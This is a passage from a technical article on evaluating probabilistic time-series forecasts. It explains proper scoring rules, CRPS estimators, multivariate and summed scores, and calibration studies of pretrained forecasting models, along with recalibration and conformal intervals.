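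Many plausible scores fail this test. Suppose that a stockout has a true probability of 70%, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. The expected penalty is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p. An honest 70% gets 0.42 and an overconfident 100% gets 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Squaring the difference gives the Brier score, which repairs it. If the true probability is q, the expected Brier score is

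q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The same algebra hints at the general structure. For a fixed p, the expected score is a straight line in q. The honest forecaster's score, q(1 − q), is a curve that bends downwards, and each line lies above it, touching it only at q = p. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, proved that, apart from technical conditions, all proper scores have this form for any type of outcome. (They count scores as rewards, so their curve bends upwards.)

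### Log score, quantile loss and CRPS

The **log score** is the negative log of the density f that the forecast gave to the outcome:

LogS(f, y) = −log f(y).

If a forecaster reports f when the true distribution is g, the expected logarithmic score exceeds the score for reporting g by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of f from g. That divergence is never negative, so the score is proper. Maximum likelihood training minimizes this score, but computing it requires a density. GANs don't provide one, and most diffusion models provide only a bound on theirs.

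The **quantile loss** scores one quantile. If q is the forecast of the quantile at level α,

QL(q, y) = α(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − α)(q − y) if y < q.

At α = 0.9, the loss per unit is nine times as large when the outcome exceeds q as when it falls short, as for the shop deciding how much stock to order. Raising q slightly reduces the loss by α per unit with probability 1 − G(q) and increases it by 1 − α per unit with probability G(q), where G is the true cumulative distribution. The expected reduction and increase are equal when G(q) = α, so the true quantile minimizes the expected loss.

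**CRPS**, the continuous ranked probability score, covers the whole distribution. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces it to a 1976 paper by James Matheson and Robert Winkler. Its definition is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ ( F(x) − 1{y ≤ x} )² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise. For each threshold x, the integrand is the Brier score of the event "the outcome is at or below x". The formula for the expected Brier score therefore applies at every threshold, and reporting F when the truth is G adds ∫(F − G)² dx to the expected score. This is zero only if the two distributions are the same, which makes CRPS strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

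CRPS is also twice the average quantile loss over all levels:

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ QL( F⁻¹(α), y ) dα.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) integrates the quantile loss over all quantile levels, so it averages over users with every possible ratio of shortage cost to surplus cost. For a point forecast it reduces to the absolute error, and it has the same units as the data. Benchmarks usually replace the integral with an average over a few quantiles, often the nine from 10% to 90%. The shape of the forecast beyond the outer quantiles then doesn't affect the score.

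Both the log score and CRPS are strictly proper, but they can rank imperfect forecasts differently. The table shows the scores of three normal forecasts with a mean of 8 when the outcome is 8.5.

| Forecast standard deviation | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.43 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2.03 | 0.73 |

The narrow forecast ranks last under the log score, while the wide one ranks last under CRPS. CRPS penalizes overconfidence fairly lightly as long as the centre of the forecast is close to the outcome.

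For this reason, a low CRPS or quantile loss is weak evidence of calibration. *Beyond Accuracy* found that, on blood-glucose data, the quantile loss closely followed the error of the median forecast. ARIMA was the best-calibrated model according to the quantile loss, but not according to the direct measure of calibration. Besher and colleagues likewise found that a different model can be best on each of calibration, sharpness and accuracy.

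### Estimating CRPS from a few draws

A sampler does not give F itself, only draws from it. A third formula for CRPS suits this case:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the draws to the outcome. On its own it would favour a forecast with all its probability on one value, the median. The second term gives credit for spread.

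Suppose that a model draws 8, 10 and 13, and the outcome is 11. The distances to the outcome are 3, 1 and 2, with an average of 2. The distances between the draws are 2, 5 and 3, which add up to 10, or 20 if each pair counts in both orders. The usual estimator averages these over all m² = 9 ordered pairs, including the pairing of each draw with itself:

2 − ½ × 20/9 = 0.89.

The "fair" estimator leaves out the self-pairings, whose distance is always zero, and divides by m(m − 1) = 6:

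2 − ½ × 20/6 = 0.33.

The usual estimator is the exact CRPS of a forecast that puts a probability of one third on each of the three values. On average, it overestimates the CRPS of the distribution behind the draws by E|X − X′|/(2m). A perfect forecast has an expected CRPS of ½E|X − X′|, so sampling inflates its score by a fraction 1/m. This is 5% with 20 draws and 1% with 100, a difference that can reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores if they are evaluated with different numbers of draws. The fair estimator is unbiased if the draws are independent.

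The bias matters more in training, because a model can reduce it by making its forecasts narrower. Suppose that the truth is normal with standard deviation 1, and a model with the right mean can choose its own standard deviation s. With m draws, the expected value of the usual estimator is

√(2/π) × √(1 + s²) − (1 − 1/m) × s/√π.

Minimizing it over s gives s² = c²/(2 − c²), where c = 1 − 1/m.

| Draws per forecast | Spread that minimizes the usual estimator | Coverage of the resulting 80% interval |
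|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 37% |
| 8 | 0.79 | 69% |
| 20 | 0.91 | 75% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 79% |

With the fair estimator, the best spread is 1 for any number of draws.

Small samples also distort coverage. A common method estimates the 10% quantile of 32 draws by interpolating between the fourth- and fifth-lowest values. Even for a perfect model, an 80% interval computed this way covers only about 75% of outcomes. In *PathFM*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed an effect of about this size in their pretrained flow-matching forecaster. Drawing 1,024 independent paths instead of 32 raised the coverage of its 80% intervals by 4 percentage points.

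The choice of estimator depends on what is being evaluated. Yao and colleagues use the usual estimator because they want to score the finite set of paths that a user receives. The ranking of models then depends on the number of paths in the set. On a benchmark of whole-path scores, PathFM scored slightly worse than the strongest competing model with 32 independent paths and slightly better with 128 or more, but all these differences were within the margin of error.

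### Scoring whole paths

CRPS scores one value at a time, so it doesn't measure whether a model captures the dependence between steps. In the café example, where any two days have a correlation of 0.8, a forecast with the right daily distributions but independent days gets the same expected CRPS as the true joint distribution.

The energy score extends CRPS to whole paths by replacing absolute differences with Euclidean distances:

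ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

Now y is the whole observed future, and X and X′ are sample paths. The energy score is strictly proper, so the true joint distribution has the lowest expected score, but the margin may be small. For two days at the café, the expected energy score is 1.89 for the true distribution and 1.94 for the one with independent days, a difference of only 3% even though the days are strongly dependent.

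The variogram score looks at differences between steps. For each pair of steps s and t, it compares the observed difference with the one the model expects:

VS(F, y) = average over pairs of ( |y(s) − y(t)|^½ − E|X(s) − X(t)|^½ )².

For the café, the expected variogram score is 0.17 under the true distribution and 0.41 if the model treats the days as independent, so the penalty for the same mistake is far larger. However, the score uses only differences between values, so adding 100 to every value of every path leaves it unchanged. The score is therefore not strictly proper, although it is proper.

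Propriety only concerns averages over infinitely many outcomes, so it does not guarantee that a score works well with realistic amounts of data. In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) tested how well scores detect errors in forecasts of simulated data, where the true distribution is known. They introduced 19 kinds of error and made each just large enough for the log score to detect it 80% of the time with 30 test windows and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Then they measured how often the other scores detected the same errors. The table gives a selection of these detection rates, averaged over problems of different sizes and using the best number of samples for each. A value near 0.05 is no better than chance.

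| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean too high in every variable | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Spread too small in one variable | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| Skewness missing | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Positive correlations missing | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| One peak of the distribution missing | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

None of the scores reliably detected missing correlations, the error that multivariate scores are meant to detect. The energy and variogram scores would have needed hundreds or thousands of test windows to match the log score at detecting them. The number of samples also matters. With fewer samples than values to forecast, CRPS and the energy score detected a wrong mean less than 20% of the time.

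These tests are demanding because the errors are small by design. Marcotte and colleagues also tried larger errors in a more realistic setting. They fitted a model to solar power data, treated the model as the truth, and measured how much profit a plant operator would lose by relying on a distorted version of it.

| Distortion | Loss of profit | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
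| Correlations removed | 2.3% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All values 5% too high | 3.0% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Small constant added | 5.1% | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

Here the energy and variogram scores always detected the missing correlations. But both hardly registered the most expensive distortion, which CRPS always detected. Anyone who evaluates sample paths therefore needs CRPS and at least one multivariate score.

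The benchmarks used in much of the flow and diffusion literature are small by these standards. The electricity data has 370 series and a horizon of 24 hours, so each forecast contains 8,880 values, and the usual test uses seven windows. The exchange-rate and Wikipedia tests use five windows each and the taxi test uses 57, with 100 to 1,000 samples per forecast. More windows would often be easy to get. The electricity data, for example, covers 5,790 time points.

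### The trouble with scoring the sum

Most of that literature reports the CRPS of the summed series, known as CRPS-Sum. The score is easy to compute and suits a user who cares only about the total, such as the operator of a whole grid. It is proper but not strictly proper, because many different joint distributions give the same total. It also treats each time step separately, so it does not measure dependence over time.

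Koochali, Schichtel and colleagues (2022), in *Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, showed how badly this score can mislead. Using data on eight exchange rates, they built a dummy forecaster that predicts the average of the eight latest rates, plus a tiny amount of noise, for every currency. The forecasts for individual currencies are absurd, but eight copies of the average add up to the same total as the eight latest rates. The table compares this dummy with the Gaussian copula model, a neural network from 2019, and with a second dummy that repeats each currency's latest rate with a little noise.

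| Forecaster | CRPS-Sum | CRPS | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copula model | 0.0070 | 0.0092 | 0.0043 |
| Same number for every currency | 0.0049 | 0.4425 | 0.2037 |
| Latest rate of each currency | 0.0048 | 0.0077 | 0.0032 |

The absurd forecaster clearly beats the neural network on CRPS-Sum, though its CRPS is 48 times worse. Its CRPS-Sum of 0.0049 would also tie for first place among the flows, diffusion models and classical models in the earlier table of results. The second dummy beats the network on all three scores, which suggests that the dataset is also a poor test of a model's quality, because exchange rates over this horizon are very close to a random walk.

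CRPS-Sum is also better at detecting missed negative correlation than missed positive correlation. For example, a forecast might treat two series, each with variance 1, as independent, which gives their total a variance of 2. If their true correlation is −0.8, the total's true variance is 0.4 and the expected CRPS-Sum is 23% above the minimum. If the true correlation is +0.8, the true variance is 3.6 and the expected score is only 2% above the minimum. Koochali and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulations, whereas the energy score responded equally in both directions. CRPS-Sum is therefore less sensitive to missed correlation between related series such as household electricity use, which tend to be positively correlated.

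Diffusion models' lead over older models on CRPS-Sum is therefore good evidence that they forecast totals better, at least on the datasets where the lead is large. It is much weaker evidence that they capture the joint distribution better.

### Averages and baselines

A benchmark also has to combine scores from series with different units and sizes. The weighted quantile loss divides the total loss by the total absolute value of the outcomes, so a product that sells 1,000 units a week affects the result far more than one that sells two. fev-bench, a benchmark for pretrained forecasters, instead divides the errors in each series by the average change from one season to the next in that series' history. The GIFT-Eval and TIME benchmarks divide each task's loss by that of a seasonal naive forecast and take the geometric mean of the ratios.

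The type of average used to combine losses across tasks can change which model ranks first. Suppose that model A has half the naive forecast's loss on one task and the same loss as the naive forecast on another, while model B has 72% of the naive forecast's loss on both. Model B ranks first by arithmetic mean (0.72 versus 0.75), but model A ranks first by geometric mean (0.71 versus 0.72).

Published rankings differ between benchmarks. In the results that Yao and colleagues collected, Datadog's Toto 2.0 has a better (lower) CRPS than Amazon's Chronos-2 on both GIFT-Eval (0.476 against 0.485) and TIME (0.539 against 0.556). On fev-bench, where higher is better, Chronos-2 scores 0.473 and Toto 2.0 scores 0.444. Both models forecast quantiles, so the number of samples doesn't explain the change in ranking. The benchmarks use different datasets and different averages, and these figures don't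 show how much each contributes.

Gneiting and Raftery point out that dividing a score by the loss of a baseline generally makes it improper, even if the original score is proper. Surprising outcomes tend to make the baseline's loss large, which shrinks the ratio, so a forecaster can gain by understating the chance of surprises. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that, for the Brier score, this incentive fades as the number of forecasts grows. It probably matters little for tasks with hundreds of test windows and more for tasks with a handful.

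### Scores as training losses

A strictly proper score can also serve as a training loss. Gneiting and Raftery note that if the model can represent the true distribution, the parameters that minimize the average score converge to the true ones as the dataset grows, and that maximum likelihood is the special case that uses the log score. CRPS and the energy score suit models that generate samples because they can be estimated from draws alone, without a density.

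Yao and colleagues first train PathFM by flow matching and compress its sampler into a single network call. They then generate eight paths per example and adjust the weights to lower the fair CRPS as well. In a controlled comparison, this last step raised the fev-bench score only from 0.447 to 0.449. Adding an energy score to the objective did not measurably change the quality of the paths.

Engression, a method that Xinwei Shen and Nicolai Meinshausen published in 2025, relies on the energy score entirely. It turns an ordinary point forecaster into a sampler in four steps:

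1. Copy the context several times and add different random noise to each copy.
2. Run the unchanged network on every copy, so that each one produces a different future.
3. Compute the fair energy score of these futures against the real one, and adjust the weights to lower it.
4. To forecast, repeat the first two steps with as many copies as the user wants paths.

The noise passes through the whole network, so the forecast distribution can take shapes that were not specified in advance. If the network ignored the noise, all its futures would be identical and the second term of the energy score would be zero, so training on this score encourages the futures to spread out. *Deep Generative Transformers for Probabilistic Time Series and Spatiotemporal Forecasting* (Pathak, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a transformer. The computation needed to run the network grows in proportion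 to the number of copies, and the computation needed for the score grows with the square of that number, but training commonly uses only two copies. The fair estimator makes this possible. With the usual estimator, two copies would push a model towards the 0.38 in the table above, little more than a third of the right spread.

In *EngressionTS*, Tomar, Pathak and Chakraborty (2026) released a software package that applies engression to many standard forecasting networks. They tested 11 networks on hourly solar, electricity and traffic data, with 24 hours of context and a 24-hour horizon. The noise was uniform between −1 and 1 in normalized units, and each forecast used 100 paths. For comparison, they also trained each network with a Gaussian likelihood, with quantile loss, and with two versions of conformal prediction, which sets the width of intervals from errors on held-out data. Engression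 had the lowest CRPS for 7 of the 11 networks on solar data, 8 on electricity and 5 on traffic.

Coverage was much worse. On the solar and electricity data, engression's nominal 95% intervals contained between 46% and 93% of outcomes, depending on the network. For example, TSMixer, a simple feed-forward network, had a CRPS of 0.025 and a coverage of 49% on the electricity data when trained by engression, compared with 0.045 and 95% when trained with a Gaussian likelihood. A user who needs the centre of the distribution would choose engression, while one who must limit the risk of extreme demand would choose the Gaussian likelihood.

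The energy score is proper and the fair estimator is unbiased, so neither explains why the intervals are this narrow. Overfitting is a more likely cause. A network that overfits makes smaller errors on its training data than on new data, and training with any proper score fits the forecast's spread to those smaller errors. The tests also used only seven windows per dataset. The ten repetitions changed the random noise at forecasting time but not the trained weights, so the reported margins of error leave out the variation between training runs.

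## How well calibrated are the forecasts?

In the engression tests, networks with a low CRPS had 95% intervals that missed up to half of the outcomes. The two broadest studies to measure calibration directly both ran pretrained forecasters zero-shot, and their results differ mainly because they tested different models. *Beyond Accuracy* reports calibration errors mostly near or below 5% and no general overconfidence. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* reports widespread miscalibration, including one model whose 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes.

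### Five quantile forecasters on six datasets

*Beyond Accuracy* tested Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM 2.0, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong, which all output quantiles. It compared them with ARIMA models and with N-BEATS, a feed-forward neural network trained on each dataset. Every model forecast 64 steps ahead, usually from 512 past values. The table shows calibration error, the average gap across nine quantiles between a quantile's stated level and the share of outcomes that fall below it. The error is 0 for perfect calibration and 0.5 if every outcome falls on the same side of all nine quantiles.

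| Dataset | Five pretrained models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly product and place reviews | 0.012–0.015 | 0.061 | 0.176 |
| Daily shop sales | 0.031–0.052 | 0.108 | 0.131 |
| Blood glucose | 0.031–0.050 | 0.092 | 0.141 |
| Heart rate | 0.048–0.077 | 0.121 | 0.204 |
| Daily crime reports | 0.014–0.035 | 0.103 | 0.168 |
| Monthly patent filings | 0.154–0.259 | 0.242 | 0.247 |
| Simulated: independent noise | 0.004–0.012 | 0.072 | 0.122 |

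A second measure gives the direction of the error by subtracting the actual coverage from the stated coverage and averaging over the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals. A positive value means overconfidence. On the first five datasets, the pretrained models scored between −0.06 and 0.11, with no consistent sign. ARIMA was underconfident, scoring between −0.26 and −0.41, because its intervals contained far too many outcomes. N-BEATS was also underconfident. On the patents dataset, every model was overconfident.

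ARIMA's poor result may come partly from the way the researchers computed its quantiles. An ARIMA model can represent independent normal noise exactly, yet its intervals on the simulated noise were 2.03 times as wide as the spread of the data. A normal forecast with twice the correct standard deviation has a calibration error of 0.11 and a directional error of −0.25, close to ARIMA's 0.12 and −0.24. ARIMA's intervals were also about twice as wide as they should have been on a simulated first-order autoregressive series.

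Other studies did not find such wide intervals. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) ran automatic ARIMA from the same software library on more than 3,000 series of monthly sales. Its standard intervals, based on a normal distribution, met their 90% target and ranked second among eight methods on a score that penalizes both misses and excess width. Chatfield's review found that classical intervals tend to be too narrow. *Beyond Accuracy* is therefore good evidence that these five pretrained models are well calibrated on most of the datasets, but weak evidence that ARIMA is poorly calibrated.

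The same study tested whether the form of the output affects calibration by keeping each pretrained network fixed and training new output layers on the same data. Quantiles, a Student-t distribution and a mixture of four distributions were about equally well calibrated. A single Gaussian was consistently underconfident and had larger errors. Fat tails could explain the underconfidence. For example, if the true errors follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the best-fitting Gaussian is widened by rare large errors, so its 80% interval covers 89% of outcomes.

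### What happens over long horizons

A model that outputs 64 steps per call has to run repeatedly to forecast 256. *Beyond Accuracy* compares three ways of doing this:

- **Feeding back the median.** The model appends its median forecast to the context and forecasts the next block. Each later block then treats the earlier ones as known. For a random walk forecast in blocks of 64, the variance at step 256 would be a quarter of the true value, and an 80% interval would cover 48% of outcomes.
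- **Branching on quantiles.** The model makes nine copies of the context, extends each with a different one of its nine quantile forecasts, and forecasts the next block from every copy. This gives 81 values per step, which the method reduces to nine quantiles again.
- **Sampling trajectories.** The model draws a random value for each step in the block, interpolating between its quantiles, and appends the draws to the context. Repeating this 100 times gives 100 paths, so a quantile forecaster becomes a sampler.

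All the models that fed their forecasts back were overconfident, though less so with longer blocks. Sampling trajectories generally gave smaller calibration errors than branching with the same block length. With blocks of 16 or 32 steps, branching often had a directional error above 0.15. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast 256 steps without feeding anything back, had no clear bias in either direction.

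Sampled trajectories can still be too narrow because the models draw the values within a block independently. Suppose a model forecasts the new café's sales in blocks of a week. Each sampled day has the correct variance of 5, but the average of seven independent draws has a variance of only 0.7. The average of seven real days has a variance of 4.1, because they share the café's popularity. The model infers the popularity from the average of the week it sampled, so its paths for the second week are too close together. Each day of that week has a variance of 1.8 instead of 5, and an 80% interval for it covers 56% of outcomes.

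*Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) found much larger failures on traffic counts taken every second. Its coverage error is the gap between the share of outcomes outside the 80% interval and the nominal 20%. This error rose from almost zero at a horizon of 10 steps to 0.73 for TimesFM and 0.56 for Moirai 2.0 at 1,800 steps. TiRex and Chronos-2 stayed below 0.06, and Toto had an error of 0.07 at the longest horizon. Michael et al. suggest that Toto did well because of its Student-t mixture, but Toto also extends its forecasts by sampling trajectories, which could explain the result equally well. The evidence is thin because only two forecasts of 1,800 steps fit into the two hours of data.

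### How averages hide errors

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* covers 14 models and 55 dataset configurations, mostly with short horizons. It uses three increasingly strict measures. Here, p(h, τ) is the share of outcomes at step h that fall at or below the model's quantile for level τ.

- The **pooled error** first averages this share over all steps and then takes its distance from τ: | mean over h of p(h, τ) − τ |.
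- The **horizon-wise error** takes the distance at each step and then averages: mean over h of | p(h, τ) − τ |.
- The **quantile-conditioned error** also separates forecasts by the value they predict. Among all the occasions on which a model puts its 90% quantile near 50 units, for example, about 90% of outcomes should be 50 or less.

Each measure is then averaged over the nine levels. The absolute value of an average can't exceed the average of the absolute values, so the pooled error is never larger than the horizon-wise error, which is never larger than the quantile-conditioned error.

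A model's calibration errors at different horizons can cancel out when they are pooled. If 98% of outcomes fall below its 90% quantile on day 1 but only 82% on day 2, the pooled share is 90% and the pooled error is zero, even though the model is off by 8 percentage points on both days. Similarly, Moirai-Small's forecasts of hourly traffic speeds in Seattle had a pooled error of only 0.008 but a horizon-wise error of 0.098, and at some hours the coverage was off by as much as 38 percentage points. *Feature Fitted Online Conformal Prediction for Deep Time Series Forecasting Model* (2025) gives an example from solar power, where a model's intervals covered 88.5% of outcomes overall but 72% at the worst time step.

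Errors in high and low forecasts can also cancel out, so that overall coverage hides them. When Moirai-Small predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted traffic congestion, 29% of speeds exceeded its 90% quantile. In both cases the model's extreme predictions were too extreme. A city that used these forecasts to issue pollution warnings would be relying on them where they are least reliable.

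Some of the difference between the measures is noise. Even a perfect forecaster's coverage varies by chance from step to step and from group to group, and the stricter measures count this variation as error. The researchers therefore compared each result with simulated data in which the dependence on the step or on the predicted value had been removed. Differences in coverage between steps were statistically significant for 82% of model–dataset pairs, and differences in coverage between predicted values were significant for 65%.

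The table gives the average errors for nine of the models.

| Model | Output | Pooled | Horizon-wise | Quantile-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | Quantiles | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | Quantiles | 0.051 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| Chronos-2 | Quantiles | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.123 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Quantiles | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.125 |
| Moirai-Base | Mixture distribution | 0.054 | 0.083 | 0.122 |
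| Moirai-MoE-Base | Mixture distribution | 0.053 | 0.083 | 0.120 |
| TabPFN-TS | Probabilities of bins | 0.063 | 0.087 | 0.120 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | Samples from bins | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.149 |
| Sundial-Base | Samples from flow matching | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 |

The pooled errors of the quantile forecasters roughly agree with those in *Beyond Accuracy*. Averaged over that study's six real datasets, the error was 0.058 for Chronos-Bolt, 0.056 for TiRex and 0.063 for an earlier version of TimesFM. *Beyond Accuracy* reaches a more favourable conclusion because of the models it tested and because it used a pooled measure. None of those models samples by design, so the study could not have found the problems with Chronos-T5 and Sundial.

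Calibration was also worse at longer horizons in the larger study. Across 21 configurations, the average pooled error rose from 0.056 for horizons averaging 49 steps to 0.097 for horizons averaging 737 steps. The error at the worst step rose from 0.130 to 0.297.

### Why are some samples too narrow?

Sundial's nominal 80% intervals covered 40% of outcomes. If its forecasts were normal and correctly centred, its standard deviations would be about 41% of the right size. Michael and colleagues independently found the same problem. On Polish electricity load, Sundial had a coverage error of about 0.45, meaning an 80% interval covered roughly 35% of outcomes. On an American share index fund, its error was above 0.50.

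Sampling alone doesn't explain this, because the Moirai models were also evaluated from 100 sample paths and were as well calibrated as the best quantile forecasters. The number of paths doesn't explain it either. Increasing the number from 20 to 500 lowered Sundial's pooled error only from 0.149 to 0.142, and that of Chronos-T5-Small from 0.108 to 0.099.

One possible cause of Chronos-T5's overconfidence is a setting borrowed from language models. Software that generates text often draws only from the k most probable tokens, to avoid odd words. An example configuration from AdityaLab, which publishes a package for running pretrained forecasters, sets k to 50 for Chronos-T5. The model's tokens represent 4,094 bins of values, and on standard normal noise the true 80% interval spans about 440 of them. If the 50 most probable bins are adjacent, every draw falls within a range of 0.3 standard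 deviations. The setting does less harm when a series is so predictable that the whole forecast fits into a few dozen bins. Rerunning the calibration tests with every bin available would show how much of the overconfidence comes from this setting.

Flow matching has a different weak point, the number of sampling steps. With too few, the sampler pulls its draws towards the mean, as in the example of the machine. If the true distribution is standard normal, like the starting noise, and the network has learned the velocity perfectly, two Euler steps give half the correct standard deviation, and an 80% interval covers 48% of outcomes. With 50 steps, Sundial's original setting, the standard deviation is only 2.5% too small and the interval covers 79%, so the step count could account for only a small part of Sundial's error at that setting.

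The cause may therefore lie in what the network learned. A flow-matching model trains on the squared error of its velocities, which does not directly score the spread of the finished samples. Quantile loss scores each quantile, and *Beyond Accuracy* suggests that this is why the models in its study were not overconfident. This can't be the whole explanation, because Chronos-T5 also trains on a proper score, the log score of its bins.

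*Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026) describes another flow-matching model, a weather forecaster, whose forecasts are too narrow. The spread of its samples was only 0.51 to 0.65 times its typical error, while a calibrated forecast with many samples would have a ratio of about 1. Two models are too few to show that flow matching in general causes narrow forecasts, and the 14-model comparison included only one flow-matching model. A fair test would train the same network on the same data twice, once with flow matching and once with quantile loss.

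### Relabelling the quantiles

A user can often improve calibration without retraining the model. Isotonic recalibration works in three steps:

1. Set aside some past forecasts whose outcomes are known.
2. For each quantile level, measure the share of outcomes that fell at or below the forecast quantile.
3. Fit a curve that never decreases through these shares, and use it to correct the levels.

If 20% of past outcomes fell below a model's "10% quantile", the curve relabels it as a 20% quantile. To obtain a true 10% quantile, the user finds the lower level that the curve relabels as 10% and uses the model's quantile at that level. On daily Seattle traffic data, for example, the 90% intervals of Chronos-2 covered only 77% of later outcomes. Recalibration replaced the 5% and 95% quantiles with the model's 2.1% and 97.5% quantiles, which raised coverage to 91%.

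The researchers fitted the curve on the earliest 20% of forecasts and tested it on the rest, using 42 of the configurations. The pooled error fell by 37% on average, the horizon-wise error by 19% and the quantile-conditioned error by 15%. The models with the largest initial errors improved most, with the pooled error falling by 58% for Sundial and about 60% for Chronos-T5, compared with 9% to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models. When the researchers chose the calibration forecasts at random from the whole period, the pooled error fell by 67% on average instead of 37%, probably because the early forecasts represent later conditions less well.

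For very narrow forecasts, a lower calibration error doesn't guarantee a usable interval. The study kept the forecast values and changed only their labels. About 16% of outcomes fell below Sundial's 1% quantile, so on average the true 10% quantile was also below it. With 100 paths, hardly any draws fall that low, and a user who wants a 10% quantile would have to extrapolate. The study also tested extrapolation for four models by fitting the correction on levels from 10% to 90% and applying it to the 1% quantile. The error there was 0.077 before correction. Isotonic recalibration raised it to 0.103, while Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve with two parameters, reduced it to 0.039.

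### What one correction cannot fix

A single curve moves the quantiles of every step in the same direction. In the example where 98% of outcomes fall below the 90% quantile on day 1 and 82% on day 2, choosing a higher quantile may correct day 2 but leaves day 1 at 98% or higher, while choosing a lower one may correct day 1 but leaves day 2 at 82% or lower. Either way, the error averaged over the two days is at least 4 percentage points.

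*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* proves this in general. At a given level, let A be the total size of the errors at steps where the share is too high, and B the total at steps where it is too low. The horizon-wise error is (A + B)/H and the pooled error is |A − B|/H, so the gap between them is 2 × min(A, B)/H. Raising the quantile leaves a total error of at least A, and lowering it leaves at least B, so no single correction can bring the horizon-wise error below min(A, B)/H, half the original gap. On the hourly Seattle speeds, recalibration increased the horizon-wise error on later data from 0.105 to 0.117.

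A single curve also shifts high and low forecasts in the same way, and in the pollution and congestion examples the dependence on the predicted value hardly changed. The paper constructs a case in which every correction that removes the pooled error raises the quantile-conditioned error by almost 0.5. The model is wrong in opposite directions in two situations but predicts the same median in both, so grouping forecasts by their median can't separate the two situations. After the correction, the medians differ and the grouping reveals the errors.

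Separate curves for each step, or for high and low forecasts, could remove more of the error, but each curve would have less data.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction, which the engression tests also used, sets an interval's width from past errors and works with any model. The basic version, split conformal prediction, takes the absolute errors of n forecasts on data the model was not trained on and ranks them from smallest to largest. For a 90% interval, the margin on either side of a new forecast is the error with rank 0.9(n + 1), rounded up.

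With 19 past errors, this is the 18th smallest. If the new error and the 19 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. It is therefore no larger than the 18th smallest old error with a probability of at least 18/20, or 90%. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model, though a poor model gets wide intervals.

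Pretrained forecasters suit conformal prediction because they need no training data from the new series. Splitting a 66-month series 80/20 between training and calibration leaves about 13 months for calibration, while a pretrained model with a 32-month context leaves 34. Thirteen errors are too few for a 95% interval because the formula uses the 14th smallest, but 34 are just enough. *Foundation models for time series forecasting* (Achour, Bouher and colleagues, 2025) compared Chronos, Lag-Llama and TimesFM with statistical models and gradient-boosted trees on four datasets. The pretrained models gave more reliable conformal intervals when data was limited, and their advantage grew as data became scarcer.

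Time series usually violate exchangeability. Errors cluster, trends change, and last year's errors may be smaller than this year's. The guarantee also concerns average coverage. An interval that covers 98% of outcomes on quiet days and 50% on the one day in six that is turbulent still has 90% coverage. Sabashvili reviews several ways of adapting the method to dependent data, each of which relies on different assumptions:

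- **Multi-step split conformal** keeps a separate list of recent errors for each step of the horizon. This deals with differences between steps, but the formal guarantee no longer holds within a single series.
- **EnbPI** averages models trained on random resamples of the data. Its coverage is approximately right in the long run if the errors are stationary and their dependence fades quickly enough.
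- **SPCI** predicts the next error's quantiles from recent errors, so it needs those predictions to be accurate.
- **Calibration across series** treats whole series as exchangeable, which requires many similar and independent series.
- **Adaptive conformal inference** widens the intervals after a miss and narrows them after a success.

The adaptive method has a guarantee that holds even when the data is not exchangeable. Let α be the target miss rate and a(t) the miss rate used to construct the interval at time t. After each outcome, the method sets

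a(t+1) = a(t) + γ (α − miss(t)),

where miss(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. Adding up these updates over T steps gives

average miss rate − α = ( a(1) − a(T+1) ) / (γT).

If a(t) falls below 0, the interval becomes infinite and the next outcome can't miss. If a(t) rises above 1, the interval becomes empty and the next outcome must miss. So a(t) stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and the difference between the average miss rate and the target shrinks to zero as T grows.

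The guarantee is weak over short periods. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) compares conformal methods on pretrained forecasters and proposes a correction for changing volatility. It uses γ = 0.005 and a 95% coverage target. With these settings and a(t) starting at 0.05, the formula guarantees an average miss rate of at most 16% over the first 100 steps and 6.1% over the first 1,000. The method could also meet the target on average by alternating between intervals that are far too wide and far too narrow.

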